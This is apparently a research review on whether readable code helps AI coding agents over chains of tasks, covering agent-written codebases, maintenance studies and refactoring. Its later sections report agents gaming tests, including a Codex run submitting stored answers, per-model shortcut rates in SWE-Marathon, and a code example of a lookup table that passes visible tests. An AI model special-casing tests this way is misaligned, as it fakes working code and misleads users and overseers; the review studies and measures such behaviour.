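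Two facts count against that as the main reason for the conflict. A 54% success rate leaves plenty of room for a loss to appear. And in CodeThread, the cases where agents succeeded only with human-written code tended to be easier, perhaps because agents fail the hardest tasks with either version. *BOBA* is more exposed to the problem. Its agents succeeded on about 90 to 96% of requests from either kind of code, and 40 to 64 of its 140 repositories dropped out for each model because the agent never produced a passing starting point.

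Selection could also hide code debt in all three experiments. If confusing code is more likely to contain mistakes, keeping only code that passes its tests removes much of the most confusing code. The failing group in SWE-Maintain may contain plenty of code debt, but no one has separated it from the errors. Selection can't explain why CodeThread found harm and SWE-Maintain didn't, since both keep only passing code, but either could underestimate the harm because of it.

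### Authorship in place of legibility

Both experiments vary who wrote the code rather than how legible it is, and authorship is a poor proxy for legibility. Some developers write obscure code, and the agents' versions in the examples above were short and clear. Trivedi's paired repositories, by contrast, differed in cleanliness. If human and agent code were equally readable, comparing authors would show no gap even if readability mattered a lot. A gap could also come entirely from differences in behaviour, as in the `shipping_zone` example.

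The agents also had little opportunity to write unreadable code. In CodeThread, they filled in three or four functions on average, and people had chosen the names, parameters and surrounding files. In SWE-Maintain, two small changes preceded the last task. Poor structure had no time to build up as it did in SlopCodeBench. Neither experiment follows agent code in live projects, where maintainers may later rewrite or remove it.

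SWE-Maintain does contain one result about simplicity. In 619 pairs, the agent's code had passed all earlier tests and the next task was still to do. Agents succeeded only when starting from their own history in 53 of these pairs, and only when starting from the developers' history in 36. Pan and colleagues tested whether six properties of the agents' earlier changes were associated with these outcomes. One was cognitive complexity relative to the developers' change for the same task. Agents were more likely to succeed only from their own history when their earlier changes were simpler by this measure. A difference of one standard deviation was associated with an estimated 2.6 times the odds, but the interval runs from about 1.1 to 12.

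Simplicity had no clear relationship with the 36 extra failures or with token use, so it's hard to say how it affected the agents. The researchers call the analysis exploratory. Four of its 24 estimates had intervals that excluded zero, and about one would be expected to by chance. Three of those four concerned whether the earlier change had reached functions that the next task's official fix would also modify. This overlap went with more extra successes and about 14% fewer tokens. The earlier change may have already done part of the next agent's work, or made the right place in the code easier to find.

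These gaps suggest how large Δp in the payoff formula might be if a model could make its working code as good a base for later tasks as the developers' code. Over eight later tasks, a five-point gap like CodeThread's would add 0.40 to expected reward, and a 1.1-point gap like SWE-Maintain's would add about 0.09. Readability would account for only part of either gain. Starting from code that fails earlier tests lowers the success rate on each new task by 7.6 points, which would reduce expected reward by about 0.61 over eight tasks if the loss stayed constant. The agent has also already missed the reward for the task it got wrong. On these figures, a model trained on chains of tasks would learn to finish each task correctly well before it learned to write clearer code.

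## Large codebases that agents write and keep maintaining

The experiments so far gave agents at most about twenty successive tasks on one program. In early 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each described a much larger project in which agents wrote all the code and then had to keep extending it. Researchers have also followed agents' code in public projects for up to a year. These projects and studies show what agents' code needs when it has to last, but they can't measure Δp directly because none of them gave agents the same task on clearer and less clear code.

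### A million lines written by Codex

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a software product that a team at OpenAI started in August 2025 with an empty repository and a rule that nobody would write code by hand. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, wrote the product, its tests, its documentation and the tools for managing the repository. Five months later, the team had grown from three engineers to seven and had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests. The repository held about a million lines, including documentation and internal tools, and hundreds of OpenAI employees had used the product.

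The team designed the repository mainly for Codex to read, a goal Lopopolo calls agent legibility. This takes more than clear code, because an agent can use only what it can reach while it runs. If engineers settle a design question in a chat thread, the agent won't know about it, just as someone hired three months later wouldn't. The team therefore moved such decisions into text files in the repository.

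The team first put all its guidance in one large instruction file. The file took up context window space that the agent needed for the task and the code, and it soon went out of date, so agents couldn't tell which rules still applied. The team replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that works like a table of contents, pointing to design documents, product specifications, a list of known technical debt, and plans that record progress and decisions on larger jobs. Automated checks look for missing links and stale pages, and an agent regularly searches for documentation that no longer matches the code.

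With the same goal, the team preferred "boring" technologies, which change little and appear often in training data. Sometimes it had Codex write a small replacement for part of a public library, because the agent could then read and test all of it. Codex can also start its own copy of the product for each change, click through it and search its logs. Many of these measures would help an agent even in a program full of badly named functions, so the project's success can't be attributed to clear code alone.

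### Friday clean-ups and the rules that replaced them

Codex copied patterns it found in the repository, including poor ones, and the code gradually became less consistent. The engineers first dealt with this by spending every Friday cleaning up what they called "AI slop". A weekly clean-up day makes up for the lost output only if the other four days are at least 25% more productive than they would be without it. Lopopolo reports that the practice didn't scale, but doesn't say whether it raised productivity that much.

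The team then wrote its preferences into the repository as "golden principles". One is to use shared utility packages instead of writing new helper functions, so that each rule stays in one place. Another is never to guess what a piece of data looks like. This invented example shows the difference:

```python
# guesses where the country might be
country = order.get("country") or order["ship_to"]["country"]

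# checks the data once, as it enters the program
order = parse_order(raw_order)   # fails if a field is missing
country = order.country
```

The first version accepts two formats, so an agent that reads it later can't tell which one is actually used and may copy the handling of both into other functions. The second version establishes the format once, so all later code can rely on it.

Custom linters, which are programs that check code against rules, enforce many of the team's preferences, including those on naming, file size and which parts of the program may depend on which others. Codex also wrote the linters. When an agent breaks a rule, the error message immediately explains how to fix the problem. Background Codex tasks also search regularly for violations, update a quality grade for each part of the product and open small refactoring requests, most of which a person can review in under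 a minute.

Regular clean-up matters more when agents imitate the code they read. At 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day, the original three engineers merged about ten a day. If one in ten copied a bad helper function, there would be five copies after a working week and about 65 after three months. Technical debt would then do harm even in code that nobody changes, contrary to Fowler's point, because agents would still use that code as a model for new code. Lopopolo recommends fixing technical debt continuously in small amounts.

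### No comparison group

Lopopolo's team estimates that it built the product in about a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand. But nobody built a second version by hand to check that estimate, or had Codex build one without the rules to measure how much they helped. Comparing earlier and later months wouldn't isolate the effect of the rules either, because the team got larger and improved its tools over that time. It also used several generations of Codex models, according to Lopopolo's interview on the podcast Latent Space.

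Engineers also chose the rules. They noticed the drift, decided what good code should look like and turned their review comments into automated checks. The project therefore shows that experienced engineers thought legible code was worth spending a fifth of their week on. It doesn't show that Codex would have maintained such code without the engineers, and the Friday clean-ups suggest it would not have, at least in the early months.

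Böckeler (2026), an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, writes in *Harness Engineering*, a commentary on Martin Fowler's website, that all the measures concern internal quality. She finds no account of how the team verified that the product does what it should. Lopopolo does describe Codex reproducing bugs and recording videos of its fixes, but gives no defect rates. Böckeler adds that OpenAI has an interest in people believing that AI can maintain code.

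In her view, the team gave up flexibility to gain reliability by fixing the architecture and strictly enforcing boundaries. She doubts that adding such checks to an older, irregular codebase would always be worthwhile, since the first run could overwhelm its developers with warnings. Lopopolo also warns against expecting the same results without a similar investment, and says the team doesn't yet know how coherent the design will remain over several years.

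### A C compiler written by parallel agents

Anthropic's project had much less human direction. Carlini describes in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a processor can run. They produced 100,000 lines of Rust code over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000. The compiler could build a working Linux kernel for three types of processor and passed 99% of the tests in most of the suites Carlini tried.

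As in SlopCodeBench, each session began with only the project's files, so Carlini told the agents to keep detailed notes on their progress. In total they read about 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million. Cutting the reading by 7%, as in the SonarSource study, would save about as many tokens as the agents wrote.

Near the end of the project, new features frequently broke existing ones. Carlini added continuous integration, which runs the tests automatically on every change, and stricter rules about what the agents could submit. This helped the agents test their work, but when he later tried to fix the compiler's remaining limitations, new features and bug fixes still often broke something that had worked. Agents in SWE-Milestone had the same trouble.

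Poor structure may have contributed, but Carlini didn't test that. The parts of a compiler depend closely on one another, and the features left until last were probably the hardest. He rates the code's quality as reasonable but far below an expert Rust programmer's. The compiler engineer Chris Lattner also reviewed the code, and Willison (2026) describes him as generally impressed.

The project gives some evidence of what agents do when nobody tells them to tidy up. Carlini let each agent choose its own next task, and most took the next obvious problem. They often wrote new code for something the program could already do. He eventually assigned one agent to merge the duplicates and another to criticise the design and restructure the code.

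*Persistent Recursive Worlds Enable Autonomous Software Evolution* (2026) reports on another C compiler that agents wrote from scratch, in 123 hours. It passed all 220 tests in one suite and 32 of 36 in another. Of the 1,015 agent runs with complete records, 91.5% contributed commits that remain in the project's final history. A commit stays in the history even if later ones replace every line of it, so this figure doesn't show how much work was wasted. Line counts can mislead too, because one agent accidentally committed a 74,107-line file of compiler output, nearly three-quarters the length of Carlini's whole compiler.

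### How long merged code lasts

In most public projects, agents and people work on the same code. In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller (2026) tracked lines written by both in 182 open-source repositories from May 2025 to May 2026. They recorded whether a later commit changed or deleted each line, and classified that commit by purpose. They counted bug fixes, security fixes and reverts (commits that undo an earlier change) as corrective.

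They compared the two groups using hazard ratios. A ratio of 1 means that later commits change or delete agents' lines at the same rate as people's, and 1.5 means the rate is 50% higher for agents' lines. The analysis compares lines within the same repository and adjusts for file type.

| Later commits | Hazard ratio, agents' lines against people's | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.11 | 0.85 to 1.45 |
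| All corrective | 1.49 | 1.05 to 2.12 |
| Bug fixes | 1.51 | 1.06 to 2.16 |
| Security fixes | 1.20 | 0.82 to 1.75 |
| Reverts | 1.42 | 0.57 to 3.54 |

Overall, agents' lines and people's lines did not differ significantly in how long they survived, although the interval is wide enough to include a sizeable difference in either direction. Results also varied widely between projects. Without adjustment, agents' lines seemed to last longer, with 75.8% surviving compared with 65.6% of people's. But they were newer on average, so later commits had had less time to change them.

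Bug fixes changed agents' lines 49% more often than people's. The absolute difference is small, because most lines never need a bug fix. Within 180 days of merging, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of people's. The true gap may be larger, since some commits that Xia and Miller attributed to people probably contain unlabelled AI-written code.

People made more than half of the bug fixes to agents' lines, and agents made most of the rest. The agents' fixes are the most relevant to whether a model benefits from its own readable code, but the data don't show how much effort any fix took or whether clearer code made it easier. A higher correction rate also doesn't reliably indicate how readable the code was. It most likely means that agents' code contained more mistakes, but clearer code can also raise the rate by revealing mistakes that confusing code would hide.

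When agents' share of a repository's code was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that a commit in the following month was corrective were about 8% higher, and about 9% higher for commits made by people. This may be partly because some projects were growing quickly and would have needed more fixes anyway.

Of the six project characteristics that Xia and Miller tested, only review had a clear link to the maintenance burden. For every additional 10 percentage points of pull requests that a project merged without review, the hazard ratio for agents' lines was about 6% higher. The interval for this estimate barely excludes no effect, and the six characteristics together explained only 6% of the variation between projects.

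*To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) reports less worrying results. Developers modify AI-generated files less often than human-written ones, and the changes tend to be smaller. People did about 83% of the maintenance on the AI-generated files. Agents did a much larger share in Xia and Miller's sample, possibly because that study included only projects where agents had been active for at least three months. Fewer changes don't necessarily mean better code. The paper acknowledges that people may rarely use the files, or may leave them alone because they are hard to understand.

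### Differences between agents

Combining all agents into one group can hide differences between them. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compared pull requests by five agents with pull requests by people and followed the merged ones for 90 days. The study appeared in September 2026, but the pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025, so the agents' models are old.

| Author | Reverted within 90 days | Typical size (changed lines) |
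|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 6.1% | 63 |
| Claude Code | 10.5% | 495 |
| Cursor | 11.4% | 96 |
| People | 11.5% | 52 |
| GitHub Copilot | 12.5% | 76 |
| Devin | 14.5% | 61 |

Codex's rate was about half the human rate, Devin's was higher, and the other three agents' rates were indistinguishable from the human rate. But users decide which agent gets which job, so Codex may have received safer tasks. The projects also differed, since all the human pull requests came from 810 repositories that contained fewer than a third of the agents' pull requests.

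Kraishan also concludes that none of the agents created more maintenance per line than people did. He counted later commits to the file that each pull request changed most, then divided by the number of lines in the pull request. Claude Code had the lowest typical score, 0.5 compared with 5.3 for people. But its typical pull request was between nine and ten times as long as theirs, which could account for nearly all of that difference even if its files needed as many later commits.

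These results are compatible with Xia and Miller's. A developer can fix a faulty line without reverting the whole pull request, and the two studies cover different projects and mostly different periods. Neither study measured how readable the code was, so they can't show whether an agent's clear code lasted longer than its unclear code.

### Whether agents clean up unprompted

At both OpenAI and Anthropic, people decided that the code needed cleaning. If agents did this well on their own, they could keep their code workable without human help. The commit histories of public projects show that agents refactor often, but users may have asked them to.

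*Agentic Refactoring* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 14,998 commits by agents in Java projects, 89% of them by Codex. It classified 26.1% as deliberate refactoring, meaning that a detection tool found at least one refactoring and the commit message matched a list of keywords. The list includes common words such as "add" and "fix", so the true share is probably lower. More than a third of the refactorings the tool found were in the remaining commits, which suggests that agents often tidy code while doing other work.

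The median change in code smells after a deliberate refactoring was zero, both for smells in the design and for smells in the details of the code. On average, each commit removed about 7 design smells and 33 detail smells, because a few commits removed a great many. Some types of refactoring helped more than others. Those that changed both a function's interface and its contents, such as moving part of a long function into a new one, typically made classes about 15 lines shorter.

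The most common operation was renaming a variable. Renaming can't remove most code smells, but the renaming experiments suggest it may help the next reader if the old name was misleading. Horikawa and colleagues didn't assess whether the new names were better.

Removing duplication seems to be the clean-up that large agent-written codebases need most, but agents seldom start it themselves. It was the main purpose of 1.1% of their refactoring commits, compared with 13.7% in an earlier survey of human developers. Duplication was the main source of growing verbosity in SlopCodeBench, and both Carlini and OpenAI's team took steps against it.

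Asking for more refactoring doesn't solve this. In *Your Wish Is My Commit*, Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026) gave five models 60 small Java programs that were already clean. A simulated user asked for refactoring ten times in a row without saying what to change. Only 454 of the 3,000 turns ended with no edit. On the shorter programs, the models changed 8 to 31 times as many lines as the original program had before they first left the code alone.

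Most of the measurable improvement came in the first turn. After that, complexity and code smells barely changed, while classes became more dependent on one another. The models also kept splitting code up and rarely merged it back. On the longer programs, GPT-5.5 moved code into new functions or classes about 23 times per program, but it made the reverse change, merging a function or class back into the code that used it, only once in every ten programs.

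The user kept asking for changes, so some of the editing just followed instructions, and this isn't evidence about unprompted clean-up. But it does show that these models were poor judges of when to stop, so a recurring clean-up task with no defined end could keep enlarging a codebase, adding text that every later agent has to search. OpenAI's background tasks avoid some of that risk because they look for violations of written rules and have nothing to change when they find none.

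## When visible tests can be passed without a sound design

Readable code can improve a model's later test scores only if passing those tests requires a working design. An agent that can see a test's expected answer can pass without one by special-casing, which means storing the answer instead of computing it. Each new test then needs only one more stored answer. The agent doesn't have to understand or change any earlier logic, so it gains nothing from having written its earlier code clearly.

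### A parser with five tests

Suppose an agent has to write a function that converts durations to seconds, and it can see five tests, for `45s`, `5m`, `2h`, `1d` and `1h30m`. Both of these functions pass all five:

```python
# stores the expected answers
def seconds(text):
    return {"45s": 45, "5m": 300, "2h": 7200,
            "1d": 86400, "1h30m": 5400}[text]

# works out the answer
UNITS = {"s": 1, "m": 60, "h": 3600, "d": 86400}

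def seconds(text):
    total = 0
    for number, unit in re.findall(r"(\d+)([a-z])", text):
        total += int(number) * UNITS[unit]
    return total
```

The first function fails on every duration that isn't in its table, and no table could list them all. A table is fine in the second function because it lists units, and there are only a few of those.

To compare the effort, suppose each stored answer takes 15 tokens and a general parser takes 120. Stored answers for five tests take 75 tokens, and the general parser takes fewer only when there are at least nine tests. Each of four later tasks adds a unit, such as weeks. Adding a unit takes 20 tokens in a clear parser like the one above, and 60 in a tangled one that handles each unit in several places. The table gives the total tokens for all five tasks, and the last column shows how much the clear parser saves compared with the alternative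 that takes the fewest tokens.

| New tests per later task | Stored answers | Clear parser | Tangled parser | Saved by clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 135 | 200 | 360 | 0 |
| 3 | 255 | 200 | 360 | 55 |
| 5 | 375 | 200 | 360 | 160 |

When each task adds one new test, the agent does best by storing the answers, so clear code gives it no advantage. With three new tests, using the clear parser takes the least effort, but an agent with a tangled parser could still store answers instead, which limits how much effort clarity saves. Clarity saves the full difference in effort between the two parsers only with five new tests. The number of tests for each new behaviour therefore matters more than the total number of tests.

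When tokens are neither penalised nor scarce, saving them doesn't affect the reward. Adding visible tests then makes code that special-cases them longer but no less successful. Stored answers always pass the tests they came from, whereas a general parser may contain a mistake. Training on visible tests alone could therefore favour stored answers, however many tests there were.

### Features that work only separately

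Real tasks involve far more behaviour than a duration parser, and visible tests cover a smaller share of it. In *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote 30 programs from specifications. The researchers' reference versions range from a parser for the JSON data format, at about 1,500 lines, to an operating-system kernel, at about 110,000. Agents could run visible tests that each checked one feature. Hidden tests combined the features. In the database task, visible tests check separately that a query can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups, while a hidden test may require all three in one query. The specification calls for such combinations, and the reference programs pass both sets of tests.

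The researchers measured the gap between the shares of visible and hidden tests passed. Visible scores were close to 100% for almost every agent, but hidden scores varied widely. The 90th-percentile gap, which one run in ten exceeds, grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. The largest gap was 21 points on programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points on programs over 25,000.

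Length explains only about a fifth of the variation, and it may not be the cause, because the larger programs also had far fewer visible tests for their size.

| Reference program | Tasks | Average lines | Average visible tests | Lines per visible test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10,000 lines | 9 | 5,100 | 53 | 96 |
| 10,000 to 25,000 lines | 13 | 13,800 | 66 | 209 |
| Over 25,000 lines | 8 | 45,600 | 54 | 844 |

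As in the duration example, the fewer tests a behaviour has, the easier it is to write code that satisfies only those tests. An experiment could separate this effect from that of length by varying the number of visible tests per feature on a single program.

Stronger models had smaller gaps on average. Zhao and colleagues found that models with higher scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, had higher hidden scores but nearly the same visible scores. No model eliminated the gap. Even Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6 had gaps of 43 to 48 points under all three methods of choosing which drafts to develop further. Newer models have replaced most of those tested, and their gaps may be smaller.

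The researchers call the whole gap reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without achieving its purpose. When they sorted the programs by cause, they found few deliberate exploits, fewer than that name suggests. Many more programs had features that worked separately but not together, or failed on edge cases. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones because it handled each kind of query separately and kept no shared record of the columns. An agent can write such a program by fixing one failing test at a time, without trying to game the score.

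The clearest deliberate case was a C compiler task. Codex first wrote a genuine but incomplete compiler, then submitted stored answers later in the same run. The table compares the two drafts. The last column shows the calculated score if all 46 visible and 299 hidden tests counted equally.

| Draft | Lines | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed | All tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored answers | 2,900 | 97% | 0% | 13% |
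| Genuine compiler | 7,900 | 53% | 43% | 44% |

The search procedure used only visible scores, so it kept the draft with stored answers and dropped the compiler. Training on the same scores would push a model toward storing answers too. Scoring the drafts on all the tests would reverse the choice, but only if the reward gave partial credit. If the reward required passing every test, neither draft would receive it, which would remove the gain from special-casing but wouldn't encourage the genuine attempt.

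A gap between visible and hidden test results can also appear without special-casing. Zhao and colleagues tested the C compiler from Carlini's project. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. On hidden tests that combined features in valid programs, it passed over 97%. Almost all its failures came from accepting invalid programs that a compiler should reject, and the tests used to develop it contained only valid programs.

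### The rate and cost of shortcuts

In SpecBench, agents could gain by fitting the visible tests because their search used those scores. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) scored agents on stricter hidden checks and looked for attempts to get around them. The researchers audited 1,300 runs, averaging 27.2 million tokens each, on 20 long programming tasks. They counted any attempt to exploit the grading or the environment, including special-casing and other shortcuts.

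Agents attempted a shortcut in 13.8% of runs and submitted one in 10.2%. None of the 132 submitted shortcuts earned any reward. GPT-5.5 submitted a shortcut in 26.0% of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 22.0%, while Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 0.5% and MiniMax M2.7 in none. Of the 526 failed runs that the researchers classified by cause, 42% ended with code that didn't work, 31% ran out of time and only 15% involved a shortcut.

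Attempted shortcuts used 5 to 45% as many tokens as honest runs on the same task. Some of that difference may come from agents giving up early on tasks that were too hard. Even so, a saving of 55 to 95% is far larger than the 7% that clean code saved in the SonarSource study. A token penalty would therefore do much more to encourage shortcuts that pass the tests than to encourage readable code.

For example, suppose an honest run succeeds 25% of the time (no agent in the benchmark exceeded 30%) and loses 0.1 points of reward for the tokens it uses. Its expected reward is 0.15. A shortcut would lose only 0.005 to 0.045 points for tokens, so it would earn more than honest work if it passed the checks more than about 16 to 20% of the time. Desai and colleagues designed their checks to make shortcuts take at least as much effort as the intended work. A shortcut that never passed the checks would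 have a negative expected reward.

The zero result covers only shortcuts the audit recognised. A language model judged each run from its record, and the researchers acknowledge that it could miss code subtly fitted to the visible tests, so they treat their rates as lower bounds.

In *The Verification Horizon*, Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026) reports that an automated review found code or logic specialised to visible tests in 30% of training runs for a Qwen model learning software tasks. This category includes anything from copied expected outputs to a condition written to fit one test's settings, so not all of these runs merely stored answers.

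The runs with test-specific code passed 51.6% of the time, compared with 60.0% for all runs, which implies a rate of about 63.6% for the remaining runs. Test-specific code was therefore not associated with more reward on average. But agents may resort to it on tasks they find hard, where it could still improve their chances of passing. Training could then reinforce it despite the lower average. Training also rewarded it often, since the figures imply that about a quarter of all rewarded runs contained test-specific code.

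### Hidden, combined and cumulative tests

Scoring agents on tests they can't see restores some of the value of good design. If the scoring tests in the parser example used other durations, stored answers would fail however few tokens they took. The agent would have to choose between the two general parsers, and clarity would save the full 160 tokens in every row of the table.

How much they restore depends on what they check. Cumulative tests are the tests of all earlier tasks, run again after each new one.

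| Tests that decide the reward | Stored answers | Features that work only separately | General but tangled program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible, one feature each | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Hidden, one feature each | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Hidden, features combined | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Hidden, combined and cumulative | Fail | Fail | Pass while the agent can still extend it safely |

Combined tests reward shared data and rules, one element of good design, because features that must work together usually need them. The database that failed most of its hidden tests lacked shared data and rules. Cumulative tests also penalize breaking old features, the kind of damage that duplicated rules and tangled functions are supposed to cause.

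Hidden tests also have to be fair. *The Verification Horizon* describes a test that a correct program would fail because the test expected a misspelled message. *Terminal-Bench-LILT* (2026), a benchmark of agents' work in different languages and regions, requires that an agent be able to infer every tested behaviour from the instructions, the data or common local knowledge. One of its tasks concerns Czech rules on non-breaking spaces, which stop a line from ending after certain short words. The rules form a closed set, so hidden sentences can fairly test patterns that the examples leave out. German VAT rates have too many legislated exceptions for a general rule, so the VAT task names a fixed list of products and a date for the law. A table of answers may well be the right design for such a list.

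Showing agents the harder tests works less reliably than scoring them on hidden ones. When Zhao and colleagues added combined tests to the visible set, the gap on the database task fell from 35 points to 9. The gap grew by 25 points on the C compiler task, as the agent struggled to satisfy conflicting demands on tightly connected code. It barely changed on several other tasks. The database result is imprecise because that task has only 11 hidden tests, each worth about 9 points. Still, the mixed results suggest that some agents failed to combine features because they lacked the ability, which tests can't provide.

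An agent can't use test results to fix a fault that no visible test reveals. In *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026), between 5.6% and 18.8% of the programs that passed every visible test failed hidden tests, depending on the method and benchmark. In one setting, all 55 of a model's programs passed the visible tests, so the repair step changed nothing, but five failed the hidden tests.

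Cuadron and Gupta ran part of their experiment both with the tests from earlier requests visible to the agent and with them hidden. With GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, seeing the tests raised success by 4 to 5 points, whether the agents built on their own code or on the developers'. The difference in success between the two starting points didn't change measurably. Earlier tests therefore seem to help an agent protect working code, but not to make one author's code a better base than the other's. However, the agents had to keep old features working in every run, and the experiment compared code by different authors rather than clear code with unclear code.

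Developers can also penalise an agent for how it reached its answer. The Qwen Team added a monitor that lowered the reward for suspicious steps, mainly looking up an existing fix. Averaged across three benchmarks, the share of runs that passed with a flagged shortcut fell from 28.6% to 0.6%, and the share that passed without one rose from 40.2% to 60.5%. A monitor like this favours honest work, but it doesn't check whether the code is easy to read.

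### Passing hidden tests with tangled code

Even perfect hidden tests can't distinguish the tangled duration parser from the clear one, because both give the right answer for every duration. Some programs in SlopCodeBench likewise passed nearly all their hidden tests with a single function of around a thousand lines. *The Verification Horizon* lists the same problem among its open questions, because a repair of the underlying cause and a workaround that hides the symptom can both pass and earn the same pass-or-fail reward.

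Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026), in *Building to the Test*, show that a test score can completely fail to reflect how code is structured. They asked agents running Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 to rebuild an existing web data table as a reusable library that behaved the same way. On a demonstration page, 222 tests checked that behaviour. In 12 of the 18 runs, agents could run the tests and see each test's name and result, but not its contents.

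The six agents without access to the tests wrote real but incomplete libraries, which passed 148 to 189 tests. Of the other 12, one never ran the tests and passed 161, and the remaining 11 passed 221 or 222. In four of those 11, all the main parts the researchers checked worked through the library, as requested. In the other seven, at least one part worked only in the demonstration page, and the library's version was missing or unused. One agent put everything in a single file of 1,758 lines and wrote no library.

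To confirm this, the researchers disabled the unused library code, and the scores stayed the same. When they disabled one part of a library that the page did use, 12 of the 29 tests for that part failed. A reward based on these tests would give a sound library and an unused one the same score, and would give a lower score to a library that the page uses but that lacks some features. Eighteen runs with two models are too few to establish how common this is, but they show that a demanding behavioural test can fail to reward good structure.

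Structure would affect the score if a later task depended on it. After the agent finishes the table, a second task could require it to use the same library in another application. That might take a few lines with a working library, but an agent with the 1,758-line file would first have to extract the table from the page. Such a task would reward reusable structure, but not necessarily readable code. A library can work in a second application even if its functions are called `f1` to `f40`, and those names would lower the agent's reward only when it had to change what the functions do.
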